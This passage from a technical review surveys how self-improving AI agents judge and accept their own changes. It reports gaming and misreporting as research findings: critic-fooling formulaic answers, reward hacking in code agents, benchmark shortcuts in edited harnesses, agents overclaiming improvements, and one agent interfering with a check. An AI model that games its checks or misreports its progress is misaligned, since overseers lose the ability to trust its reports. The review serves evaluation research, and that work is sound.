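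The larger obstacle for a self-improving system is that most changes have no single right answer to recompute. Suppose the proposer edits a prompt to tell the agent to check units. The critic could read the logs and write its own edit first, but that edit might fix a different problem, or fix the same one in different words, so a mismatch would show very little about whether the proposed edit helps. Zhou suggests having the critic commit to a rubric or an executable test instead, but leaves this for future work.

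### Accuracy that rises and then collapses

Training a model on its own verdicts can produce large, real gains, at least for a while. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without using the answers. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly matching that of a second model trained on the true answers.

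This result is very different from Zhou's on the same questions. The most likely reason is that this model could write out its reasoning and had a lot of unused ability, so it could easily earn approval by producing better solutions. Zhou's model had to answer without reasoning, so it could improve very little whatever the reward.

When Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write formulaic solutions that repeated the answer many times or claimed that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

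Showing the critic a few correct answers largely prevented accuracy from falling. In one version, accuracy remained stable when 10% of the critic's grading prompts included the correct answer, and it declined only slightly when 1% did.

The logarithm in the reward may explain why as little as 1% was nearly enough. An answer that raises the critic's probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% increases the reward by about 0.1. If the critic can detect that the answer is wrong and lowers that probability to one in 20,000, the reward falls by about 10. This penalty is about a hundred times the gain, so it could offset the benefit of misleading the critic even if it applied to only one prompt in a hundred. Rentschler and Roberts didn't test this explanation, and a reward that only counted yes and no verdicts might need many more true answers.

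The percentages probably don't carry over to a system that tests a random sample of its own edits. Training a model involves thousands of graded answers, so checking 1% of them still gives a useful number of checks. At that rate, a system that proposes 100 prompt edits would check only one of them.

Known answers can also support training on qualities that have no answer key. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on reading-comprehension questions with known answers, and added a reward based on the model's own judgment of whether the passage supported its answer. They then tested it on passages that contradict common knowledge, where a good reader should follow the passage. It got 70.4% right, compared with 61.8% after training on the known answers alone. But its average accuracy on the ordinary reading questions was lower, at 57.0% instead of 62.1%.

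### Training the critic against known results

All these critics relied on the judgment the model already had. Another approach is to train the critic on results that don't depend on its own verdicts.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether its own solutions to mathematics questions were right. A program compared each solution with the reference answer, and the model was rewarded only for correct judgments. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that the model couldn't do well by approving every one.

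They compared this with ordinary training, which rewards a model for solving the problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and how often each model correctly judged solutions written by a separate model:

| Qwen2.5 model | Problems solved after training to solve | Problems solved after training to judge | Correct judgments before training | Correct judgments after training to solve | Correct judgments after training to judge |
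| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. They also used fewer tokens, only about a quarter as many for the largest model. Training models to solve problems didn't reliably improve their judgment, and it made the 3-billion-parameter model a worse critic. A self-improving system may therefore get better at its tasks without its critic improving.

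Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the highest average for the smallest and largest models. Even after training, about a third of the critics' judgments were wrong. Chen and colleagues tested only small models on mathematics, and they measured whether the judgments were right, not how well the models estimated their own chance of error.

Task results can also anchor a critic's training, in place of reference answers. In *ICRL*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model as both a solver and a critic on tasks such as online shopping and household chores in a text simulation. When the solver failed, the critic wrote advice and the solver tried again. The critic received the full reward if the second attempt succeeded, and otherwise a reward equal to any improvement in the task's own score.

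This training produced a useful and concise critic. Its advice, which averaged 57 tokens, raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's success rate on the household tasks from 90.5% on the first attempt to 95.0%. Advice from a separate 32-billion-parameter model raised the rate to 94.5% and took 527 tokens. On the shopping tasks, the small critic raised success from 76.0% to 78.5%, and the larger one raised it to 80.0%.

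The training also improved the solver's first attempts. Its average success rate across all the agent tasks was 57.8%, compared with 52.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. An earlier method that uses critiques without training the critic achieved most of that gain, reaching 56.6%.

Lin and colleagues used the environment to determine whether an attempt had succeeded, and this critic only wrote advice after a failure. Their results are a good reason to let a model diagnose what went wrong in its logs, but they provide little evidence about whether it can tell a successful change from an unsuccessful one.

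### Learning to admit that a proof is wrong

The strongest evidence for a trained self-critic comes from Shao, Luo and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). They wanted a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which a program can't check against an answer key. When they asked an early version to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to mark the proof as correct even when a separate critic could easily find the flaws.

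They trained that separate critic on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The closer its score came to the expert's, the higher its reward. But the critic could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while reporting errors that didn't exist. The researchers therefore had experts grade the critic's explanations too, and used those grades to train a second critic that checks whether the reported errors are real.

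The proof-writing model then learned to assess its own work. Of its reward, 76% depended on the critic's score for the proof and 24% on an honest self-assessment. If its explanation is sound, the reward works out as follows:

| Critic's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a model writes a wrong proof, it gets a higher reward for admitting the proof is wrong than for claiming it is right. A correct proof gets a much higher reward than either, so the model can't do well just by writing bad proofs and admitting they are wrong.

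This reward encourages correct verdicts but not calibrated probabilities. It subtracts the distance between the model's score and the critic's, whereas the Brier score subtracts the squared distance. Suppose a model gives its proof a 60% chance of deserving a 1 and a 40% chance of deserving a 0. On average, the accuracy part of the reward is 0.6 if the model answers 1, 0.5 if it answers 0.5, and 0.4 if it answers 0. The model therefore maximizes this part of the reward by scoring the proof as complete, as it would if the chance were 99%.

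As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining the critic to preserve the generation-verification gap. At first this required new scores from experts, but in the last two rounds they used many readings by the critics instead. A proof got a low score if several readings found the same level of fault and the second critic confirmed the errors. It got a 1 if no reading found a real error. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

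By then the system was training on its own verdicts, which is how the critics in the earlier experiments drifted. Unlike those critics, its critics had started from expert judgments, and a low score had to be based on specific errors that a second reading could confirm. The researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but give no figures.

The contest results provide an outside check on the model's grading. For each problem, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the proof that the model had scored highest. The model fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three competitions held in 2024 and 2025, including 11 of the 12 on the undergraduate Putnam exam. Its proofs for the solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and it had usually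 found the real flaws in its proofs for the others.

So one model, acting as both proposer and critic, could mostly identify which of its proofs were right. Twenty-four problems are too few to establish a reliable error rate, and 64 readings of 64 proofs is far more checking than most systems do. Proofs also suit a critic that works by reading because, unlike a prompt edit, a proof contains everything needed to judge it.

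## Experiments on the acceptance rule itself

Many systems run the new version and keep it if its score rises, instead of having a critic read each edit. Such a rule can be perfect when runs have a time limit and scores are exact. But real scores are partly luck, and they will often rise by chance when a system compares them hundreds of times on the same small set of tasks.

Suppose a system tests each proposed edit on 40 tasks and accepts it if the new version beats the old one on more tasks than it loses. An edit that makes no real difference can still pass, because the agent's answers vary from run to run. If the two versions get different results on ten tasks, and each result is equally likely to favor either version, the new version wins more than half of the ten 38% of the time. After 20 such edits, the system will have accepted seven or eight on average, and each will look like an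 improvement because of the optimizer's curse.

Reusing the tasks would be a problem even if the agent always gave the same answers. The proposer usually sees which tasks the agent failed, so it can write edits that help only on those 40 tasks. Small task sets also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores on 120 other examples differed by more than eight points.

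### Betting on the tasks where two versions differ

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces the simple rule with a statistical test. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and the test ignores any task that both solve or both fail. This removes the luck of drawing easy or hard tasks.

The test treats the remaining tasks as a series of bets on the new version. It starts with a wealth *E* of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of its current wealth each time:

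- If only the new version is right, *E* becomes *E* × (1 + λ).
- If only the old version is right, *E* becomes *E* × (1 − λ).

The system accepts the new version as soon as *E* reaches 1/α, where α is the maximum allowed false acceptance rate. If it runs out of tasks first, it keeps the old version.

ZayxShawn set α to 5% and λ to one half, so the wealth has to reach 20. Each win multiplies it by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so the new version needs eight. If it loses once, it needs ten wins.

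If the new version is no better than the old one, every bet is fair or worse, and the average wealth can't rise above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, because with a higher chance, a gambler who stopped at 20 would average more than 1. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds however often the system checks the wealth.

Ordinary statistical tests no longer guarantee their nominal false-positive rate when a system checks them repeatedly and stops at the first good result. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulated this for a loop that improves robot controllers, applying an ordinary paired test after every 100 trials, up to 1,200. Controllers that were no better passed 16.1% of the time, about three times the nominal rate.

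In the example with ten disputed tasks, PACE would accept a useless edit only if it won the first eight, a 1 in 256 chance. But the test would also miss good edits. An edit that wins each disputed task with 80% probability is worth 15 points on the 40 tasks, but would have only a 17% chance of being accepted. More tasks would help with an edit like that, but not with every useful edit, because with half the wealth staked, an edit has to win about 63% of disputed tasks before its wealth tends to grow. A smaller stake would catch weaker improvements but take longer to accept strong ones.

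### How the two rules compared

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics questions. A separate language model proposed one prompt edit per round, and the acceptance rule used the same 40 tasks throughout. Another 120 tasks, which the rule never used, served as an audit. An accepted edit counted as false if accuracy on the audit tasks didn't rise.

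The first experiment had five runs per model. Its starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove, so each run had one large improvement to find. The second experiment had three runs per model and no planted improvement, and the agent's answers varied randomly.

| Experiment | Model | Edits accepted per run, simple rule | Share false, simple rule | Edits accepted per run, PACE |
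| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful instruction to remove | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 |
| Harmful instruction to remove | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 |
| No real gain available | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 |
| No real gain available | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 |
| No real gain available | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 |

In every run of the first experiment, PACE accepted the removal of the harmful instruction and no other change. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained about 57 points under either rule. The larger model gained 74 points under PACE and 54 under the simple rule, which sometimes accepted damaging edits. However, the results varied too much between runs to be sure of that 20-point difference. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

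An instruction that lowers performance by 57 points is easy to detect. When ZayxShawn planted a milder one that lowered it by about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of those points on average. The simple rule recovered all 18, but 17% of the edits it accepted were false.

In the second experiment, the simple rule's edits lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about five points. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy did not fall overall, even though all its accepted edits were false. PACE accepted one edit across three runs for each of the two smaller models, and the reported rates imply that both were false. The audit is noisy too, so some of the simple rule's edits probably passed both the rule and the audit by chance.

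An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in both experiments. So much of the benefit seems to come from comparing versions on the same tasks and requiring strong evidence, though with betting, nobody has to choose the number of tasks in advance.

These were small models from one family, and the system edited only their prompts. ZayxShawn also treats the effect of reusing the 40 tasks as an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle. An edit that the proposer has tailored to those tasks can pass the betting test legitimately and still be useless on other tasks.

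### An error budget for a whole run

PACE's 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so a run that tests 200 useless candidates could still accept up to ten of them on average.

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues limits the chance of making even one false acceptance during a run. It has a total error budget δ, and one way to divide it is to give the *k*th candidate

α = δ / [*k*(*k* + 1)].

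These amounts add up to at most δ however long the run lasts. With a budget of 5%, the first candidate gets 2.5% and the tenth gets 0.045%. If the system used PACE's bets and staked half its wealth each time, the first candidate would need ten straight wins, the tenth 19 and the hundredth 31.

A good edit that arrives late therefore needs much more evidence. ZayxShawn tried a different correction for repeated testing and found that it sometimes missed the planted improvement entirely. Wu and colleagues' guarantee also holds only if the system can't rewrite the testing process and each candidate is tested on valid new evidence, collected after that candidate is final. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adds a correction for edits that change the conditions of their own test, but doesn't prove that the combined method is safe.

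To see how often errors occur without such protection, Wu and colleagues simulated a program that adjusts a setting for numerical integration. The program kept any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, each lasting 40 rounds, it accepted at least one change that brought no improvement.

Rerunning only borderline results is a safeguard that takes less compute. *AutoScientists* (2026) accepts a gain outright if it exceeds two standard deviations of the score's normal variation between runs, and confirms smaller gains with a second run. If each version's first score comes from a single run, a change with no real effect would still exceed the two-standard-deviation threshold about 8% of the time.

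### Gains on failed tasks and losses on solved ones

Since an edit can fix some tasks and break others, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, measure the two effects separately. Let *Z* be the share of tasks the current agent fails, *L* the part of the overall gain that comes from those tasks, and *D* the average size of the change on tasks it solves, in either direction. The overall gain is then at least

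*L* − (1 − *Z*)*D*.

For example, suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks and an edit fixes a quarter of the failures, which adds ten points to the overall success rate. If the success rate on the tasks it already solved changes by ten points on average, that lowers the overall rate by at most six points, so the edit still gains at least four.

Their acceptance rule has two parts. The measured gain on failed tasks must reach a threshold τ, and the measured change on solved tasks must stay below a threshold δ (unrelated to the error budget above). The system chooses τ large enough to cover the greatest loss that δ allows, plus measurement error. This limits the chance of accepting an edit that doesn't help.

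The rule also creates a performance ceiling. If δ is ten points, an agent that solves 95% of its tasks can gain at most five points from the tasks it fails, but the rule has to allow for a loss of 9.5 points on the others. It would therefore reject even an edit that fixed every failure and broke nothing. For tasks scored pass or fail, the ceiling at this δ is about 91% with exact measurements and lower with noisy ones.

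Cai and colleagues avoid this ceiling with a second rule that subtracts the losses measured for each edit instead of the largest loss allowed. But confirming small gains still takes many test runs. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs must grow at least in inverse proportion to the agent's remaining distance from a perfect score. This applies to any rule with a low false acceptance rate, if the agent's failure rate stays fixed.

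They also tested how many good edits a strict rule misses. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 288 edits to its own harness for DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. They applied the rule to each edit using 48 tasks, and separately ran every valid edit three times on 56 audit tasks. In the audit, 95 edits met the target of adding at least five points on failed tasks while changing results on solved tasks by no more than 50 points. The rule had accepted only two of these 95 edits, and no others.

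Those 93 edits were not necessarily all improvements. The limit on changes to solved tasks was so loose that an edit could meet the target and still make the agent worse overall, and some edits probably met it by luck. But at least one rejected edit clearly helped on the audit tasks, raising the number of successful attempts from 56 to 89 out of 168, or about 20 points. On the 48 validation tasks, its estimated gain from failed tasks had been 14.6 points, but the lower end of the margin of error was 3.8, just short of the required five. A self-improving system can therefore stall because it has too few test tasks, even when its proposer writes useful edits.

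*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule with no margin of error. A model studies its failures on one group of tasks and proposes edits to its own harness, without seeing its logs from a second group. The system accepts an edit if the number of passes rises in at least one group and doesn't fall in either.

This rule rejects edits that trade losses in one group for gains in the other, but it does little about noise. Suppose a useless edit changes ten results in each group at random. The rule accepts it about 33% of the time, compared with 41% for the simple rule applied to both groups together. When several edits pass in one round, the system merges them without applying the rule to the combination.

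The final harnesses scored higher on both groups for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Some gains were far too large to be luck. GLM-5's pass rate on the second group rose from 41.1% to 77.8% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several apps. Others were tiny, such as GLM-5's one extra pass in 66 attempts on SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues call the second group "held-out", but the acceptance rule used it in every round, so its scores aren't an independent test. The rule rejects any edit that lowers either score, which makes improvement on both groups likely even without a real gain.

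### When the score comes from a critic

PACE needs only a winner for each task, so when no test exists, a critic could pick the winner by comparing the two versions' answers. Like averaging repeated readings, using PACE this way would deal with the critic's random errors but not its biases.

Suppose a critic favors long answers, and an edit makes the agent's answers longer but no better. If the critic prefers the longer answer 80% of the time, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 16 comparisons. The 5% guarantee still holds, but only for the claim that the critic prefers the new version. More comparisons make the system more likely to accept the useless edit.

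Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, measured a critic's errors in a small pilot. An agent repeatedly edited a web page to persuade simulated visitors to sign up. There were three runs of six edits for each acceptance rule:

| What decided whether to keep an edit | Edits accepted per run | Share of accepted edits with no gain | Final sign-ups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
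| The agent's own claim | 6.0 | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the page and the edit | 3.0 | 44% | 86.7 |
| The visitor simulation | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 |

The page started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The agent claimed that all 18 edits were improvements, so relying on its claims meant accepting every edit. The stronger model accepted 40% of the edits that didn't help and rejected about 38% of the edits that did. Its reasons were often sensible, but it had no way to determine how these particular visitors would respond. On another task, where anyone could check the page against a list of requirements, the stronger model accepted no useless edits, but the agent's own claims were still wrong half the time.

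Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, give a general limit on any rule that uses only evidence available to the agent:

false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − *TV*.

Here *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how much the distribution of evidence for harmful changes differs from the distribution for other changes. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Both error rates can be below 10% only if *TV* is above 0.8, no matter how carefully the same evidence is analyzed.

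### Gains that more testing would confirm

Running the code replaces the critic's opinion with a test, but the test may measure the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper that Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint in *SpecBench*, measured how often this happens. Three leading models each spent 100 steps optimizing 43 small GPU programs. The agents saw how fast each program ran on its own, while the researchers also measured whether it sped up the training of a complete model. In 73.8% of cases, the first measure improved and the second didn't. The figure was 46.8% for ten algorithm-design problems where the agents saw results for only some of the test cases.

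The paper calls all of these cases reward hacking, which is a broad use of the term, because a program can really be faster without making much difference to the larger system that uses it. Whether or not a case is really hacking, an acceptance rule based on the visible measure would keep the change, and repeating the speed test would only confirm the gain. As the agents continued, the gap between the rates of visible and real success widened from 26 percentage points at step 10 to 58 at step 100.

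Asking the agents to review their own work for reward hacking gave mixed results. A review after every apparent improvement reduced the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics programs but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the algorithm problems. Reviews at random steps helped with the graphics programs when the chance of a review was 15% per step, but not when it was 10% or 20%, so the benefit may depend on luck as well as timing.

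Self-improvement doesn't always make reward hacking worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found that reward hacking declined across successive versions of an agent on similar graphics tasks, which the system hadn't used to select those versions. The measurements don't show which edits caused the decline.

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in systems that edit their own or another model's harness. They found statistically significant gains in 21 of 25 settings, then disabled shortcuts that worked only because of how the benchmark was built. On average, this removed 54% of the gain, and giving the original harness more computing power reproduced another 14%. In one case, the edited harness solved every simulated household task in the search set with fixed rules, without ever calling the language model. In five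 of the 21 settings, the final harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. A test like PACE would probably have accepted many of these edits, because the gains were real on the tasks used to select them. Ding and colleagues found that validation scores weren't enough to prevent the overfitting either.

Guo and colleagues tested hiding the acceptance test from the agent. Their agents wrote programs to play Atari games, along with tests for those programs. GPT-5.5's Breakout programs passed all the agent's own tests but averaged only 7.4 points, compared with about 30 for a human. When those tests decided which changes to accept, the average was 7.2. When a hidden audit compared each new program with the old one and the agent learned only whether the new program had passed, the average rose to 15.2. When the agent could also see the audit scores, the average was 8.3. These averages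 come from three runs with widely varying results, but for all six models tested, showing the scores never raised the average.

Even a hidden audit can become less reliable with reuse, because each accept or reject decision reveals a little about it. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reusing the same audit requires a separate argument that its results remain valid. Guo and colleagues' audit also allows small drops in score, so a long series of slightly harmful edits could pass one at a time.

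## Records of agents that rewrote their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that repeatedly rewrote its own code. Its public logs show how each edit performed on a real benchmark.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple agent that had one tool for running shell commands and another for editing files. In the SWE-bench experiments it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never changed. A typical round has four steps:

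1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. Another model, o1, reads the log of a task the agent failed, along with the hidden tests and their results, and proposes one general improvement to the agent's code.
3. The agent makes the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

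The diagnosis and the edit depend on a model's judgment, but the benchmark's tests grade the result. No critic reads the edit to decide whether to keep it.

The archive keeps any working agent, even one that scores lower than its parent. An agent's score affects how often the system builds on it. With equal numbers of working offspring, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves 20%. Because low scorers stay in the archive, an edit that lowers the score can still lead to a better agent later. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two such edits, and a rule that kept only agents that outscored their parents would have rejected both.

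Some edits also reintroduced model judgment by having the agent attempt a task several times and a model choose the best attempt. The benchmark measured that critic's performance only indirectly, through the tasks the agent solved.

### The gains, and how far they carried over

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks used during the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the original. The original agent scored about the same on both sets, so the best agent's lower score on the full set looks like the optimizer's curse. The drop would probably be larger on new tasks alone, since the full set includes the tasks from the search.

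Zhang and colleagues also moved the best agents to other benchmarks and models:

| Where the agent evolved | Where they tested it | Original agent | Best agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
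| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The first row is the strongest evidence of real improvement, because the score doubled on a benchmark that played no part in the search. The last four rows change the model but not the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues count all of them as evidence that the improvements generalize, which seems generous for the last two, where the gain is little more than a point.

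In a separate experiment, they report that one agent raised its score by interfering with a check instead of solving the problem.

### Whether the diagnosis guided the edit

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* uses the logs to test whether scores rose because o1 found faults and the agents fixed them. The system has o1 diagnose a task drawn at random from the agent's failures. If the diagnosis has no effect specific to that task, the resulting edit should repair it about as often as it repairs the agent's other failures. The idea comes from a 1943 experiment by Luria and Delbrück, who asked whether mutations in bacteria respond to the condition that selects them.

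Of 145 edits with the necessary data, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for the failures o1 saw and 11.6% for the others, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0). A betting test similar to PACE ended with a wealth of 0.15, below the 20 required as evidence of an effect. An advantage of eight percentage points would probably have shown up, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

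An edit that removes the cause of a failure should repair that failure more often than it repairs a randomly chosen one, unless all the failures have the same cause. This holds even though o1 had instructions to propose general improvements. In practice, its proposals were often generic. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 responded to three different failures with the same suggestion, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

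That suggestion may well have been good. The test shows no sign that the particular failure steered the edits, but it doesn't show that the edits were useless. In some rounds the system skipped the diagnosis and used a goal the designers had written, such as avoiding empty patches. Across the SWE-bench runs, edits with these goals changed the score by an average of 0.34 points, compared with 0.33 for edits based on o1's diagnoses.

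### How selection can raise scores without better edits

A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about 7 of the 58 tasks that both versions attempted and broke about 6. The average change was a gain of 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Some of that spread is noise, since each agent was tested only once. Removing the estimated noise of 3.3 points leaves a standard deviation of √(7.2² − 3.3²) ≈ 6.4 points. Many edits therefore had large real effects, both good and bad.

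Choosing among such edits can produce steady progress even if the edits don't help on average. The paper simulated each run 2,000 times with edits whose average effect was zero. The simulations used the system's own selection rules and the spread, noise and share of working agents estimated from the real run.

| SWE-bench run | Highest real score | Median highest score in simulations | Middle 90% of simulations |
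| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| Latest working agent always replaces the last | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

The simulations reuse measurements from the runs they imitate, so they show only that selection alone could explain the rise. The third run, which kept every working edit regardless of its score, is more direct evidence. It never scored above 23.3% in 80 rounds, and it probably would have if the average edit had added more than about half a point.

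The wide simulated ranges are also a reason for caution when comparing single runs. Random variation in which edits turn up could produce a gap as large as the one between 50% and 39%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as evidence that self-improvement helps. Results may vary less on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

These figures also imply a rough starting estimate for a critic. If the true effects of working edits follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 6.4, about 57% of them help. Only 49% of attempts left a working agent, so about 28% of all attempts helped. A critic with no other information should therefore give each proposal about a 28% chance of helping.

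The benchmark is much more informative here than in the earlier example of prompt edits, because edits to a crude agent make a big difference to its performance. With 3.3 points of noise, the shrinkage formula keeps 79% of the difference between an edit's score and the average, compared with 20% for the prompt edits. A measured gain of ten points therefore implies a true gain of about eight. Once an agent is well tuned, the same tests will probably be less informative about each edit.

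### What improved when the agent edited itself

Zhang and colleagues argue that a better coding agent should also be better at improving its own code. The logs support a narrower version of this claim. Agents that edited themselves kept producing working code, but better agents' edits didn't raise the score by more and, if anything, raised it by less.

On SWE-bench, the share of self-edits that left a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second, while the original agent's success at editing its descendants fell. On Polyglot, 75% of self-edits left a working agent, compared with 23% of edits by the original agent. Having more working agents to choose from helps selection even if the average candidate is no better.

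### When relevant feedback does help

The same paper reports two controlled studies in which feedback did steer the edits. In the first, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions by following short written instructions. It then received one question it had failed, with its response and the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions. Some runs began with sound instructions, and others began with three wrong rules added, such as rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten.

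| Starting instructions | Question shown repaired | Other failures repaired | Average change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 51.9% | 27.4% | −19.0 points |
| With wrong rules | 60.7% | 24.4% | +5.4 points |

The edits fixed the model's answer to the question it had seen, but they badly damaged instructions that already worked, and only 4 of 27 rewrites improved the score. More than half of the newly wrong answers had problems with form, such as running out of space or lacking the required answer line. Rewrites often dropped the sentence that kept answers short and in the right format. More lenient scoring cut the average loss to 9.8 points.

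The model was also a poor critic of its own instructions. One of the wrong rules was to write counts in words, so the model answered "five" when the correct answer was "5". It mentioned the rule in 7 of its 12 diagnoses of such failures, and in 6 of those it wrongly claimed that the rule had not been followed. None of the 12 rewrites fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly. In a follow-up that explicitly allowed changes to rules about how to write answers, one rewrite in 11 fixed it.

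The second study tested the edits on held-out questions, following an analysis plan written before data collection. Qwen3-4B repaired a failed question 20 percentage points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing another from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 6.7 points, which could be chance. This time the model couldn't change the format instructions, and its edits did much less harm. Qwen3-4B's held-out accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points when there was a wrong rule to remove and fell slightly when there wasn't.

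The largest held-out gains came from an agent that wrote short programs to query a toy shop's database. Its helper code had planted bugs, including one that made it read only the first page of orders. When the researchers pointed the model to the right piece of code and showed it a relevant failure, held-out accuracy rose by 11.2 points, compared with 4.4 when the model could rewrite everything. Even without planted bugs, edits to the right piece raised accuracy by 9.8 points, because the agent made systematic mistakes such as comparing dollars with cents.

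Feedback therefore seems to help most when many failures share one cause that the editor can change. The Darwin Gödel Machine differs from these studies in several ways, so their results don't show why its diagnoses didn't guide its edits. One plausible reason is that its editing agent saw only o1's general proposal, not the failure itself.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the system chooses which agent to edit next. An agent with a high score may produce poor descendants, while a weaker one may lead to better agents later. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate an agent's promise by pooling the test results of that agent and all its descendants:

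promise = total tasks passed / total tasks attempted.

Suppose one agent passes 30 of 60 tasks and its two children pass 20 and 22. Together they pass 72 of 180, so the first agent's promise is 40%. Another agent passes only 24 of 60, but its children pass 33 and 36, so its promise is 93/180, or 52%. The system would usually edit the second agent next. The choice is partly random so that agents with few test results are sometimes chosen too.

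Wang and colleagues compared several estimates with the best score that an agent's descendants actually reached, leaving out results that would have made the comparison circular. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for the pooled estimate and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's estimate, which uses the agent's own score. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. With equal weights, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.41, so part of the pooled estimate's advantage comes from agents with a lot of data.

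The benchmark's tests graded every agent, and the search procedure was separate from the code that the agents edited. The best agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine. In a run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the best agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%.

The held-out test used 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that were not in that set. The original agent solved 34.8% of them and the best agent solved 40.1%. This gain of 5.3 points, compared with 8.2 on the tasks used in the search, suggests that most of the improvement was real. The best agent also matched SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent running on the same model, solving about one more task.

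Cambridge MLSys' *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a successor, RQGM, in which the evaluators are agents that evolve alongside the agents they score. The argument for this is that a fixed evaluation falls behind as the system improves. This risks the shared bias described earlier, because a new evaluator may prefer whatever the new agents produce. RQGM includes a step for anchoring the evaluators, and whether its scores can be trusted would depend largely on how well that step works.

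### Rewriting the part that proposes changes

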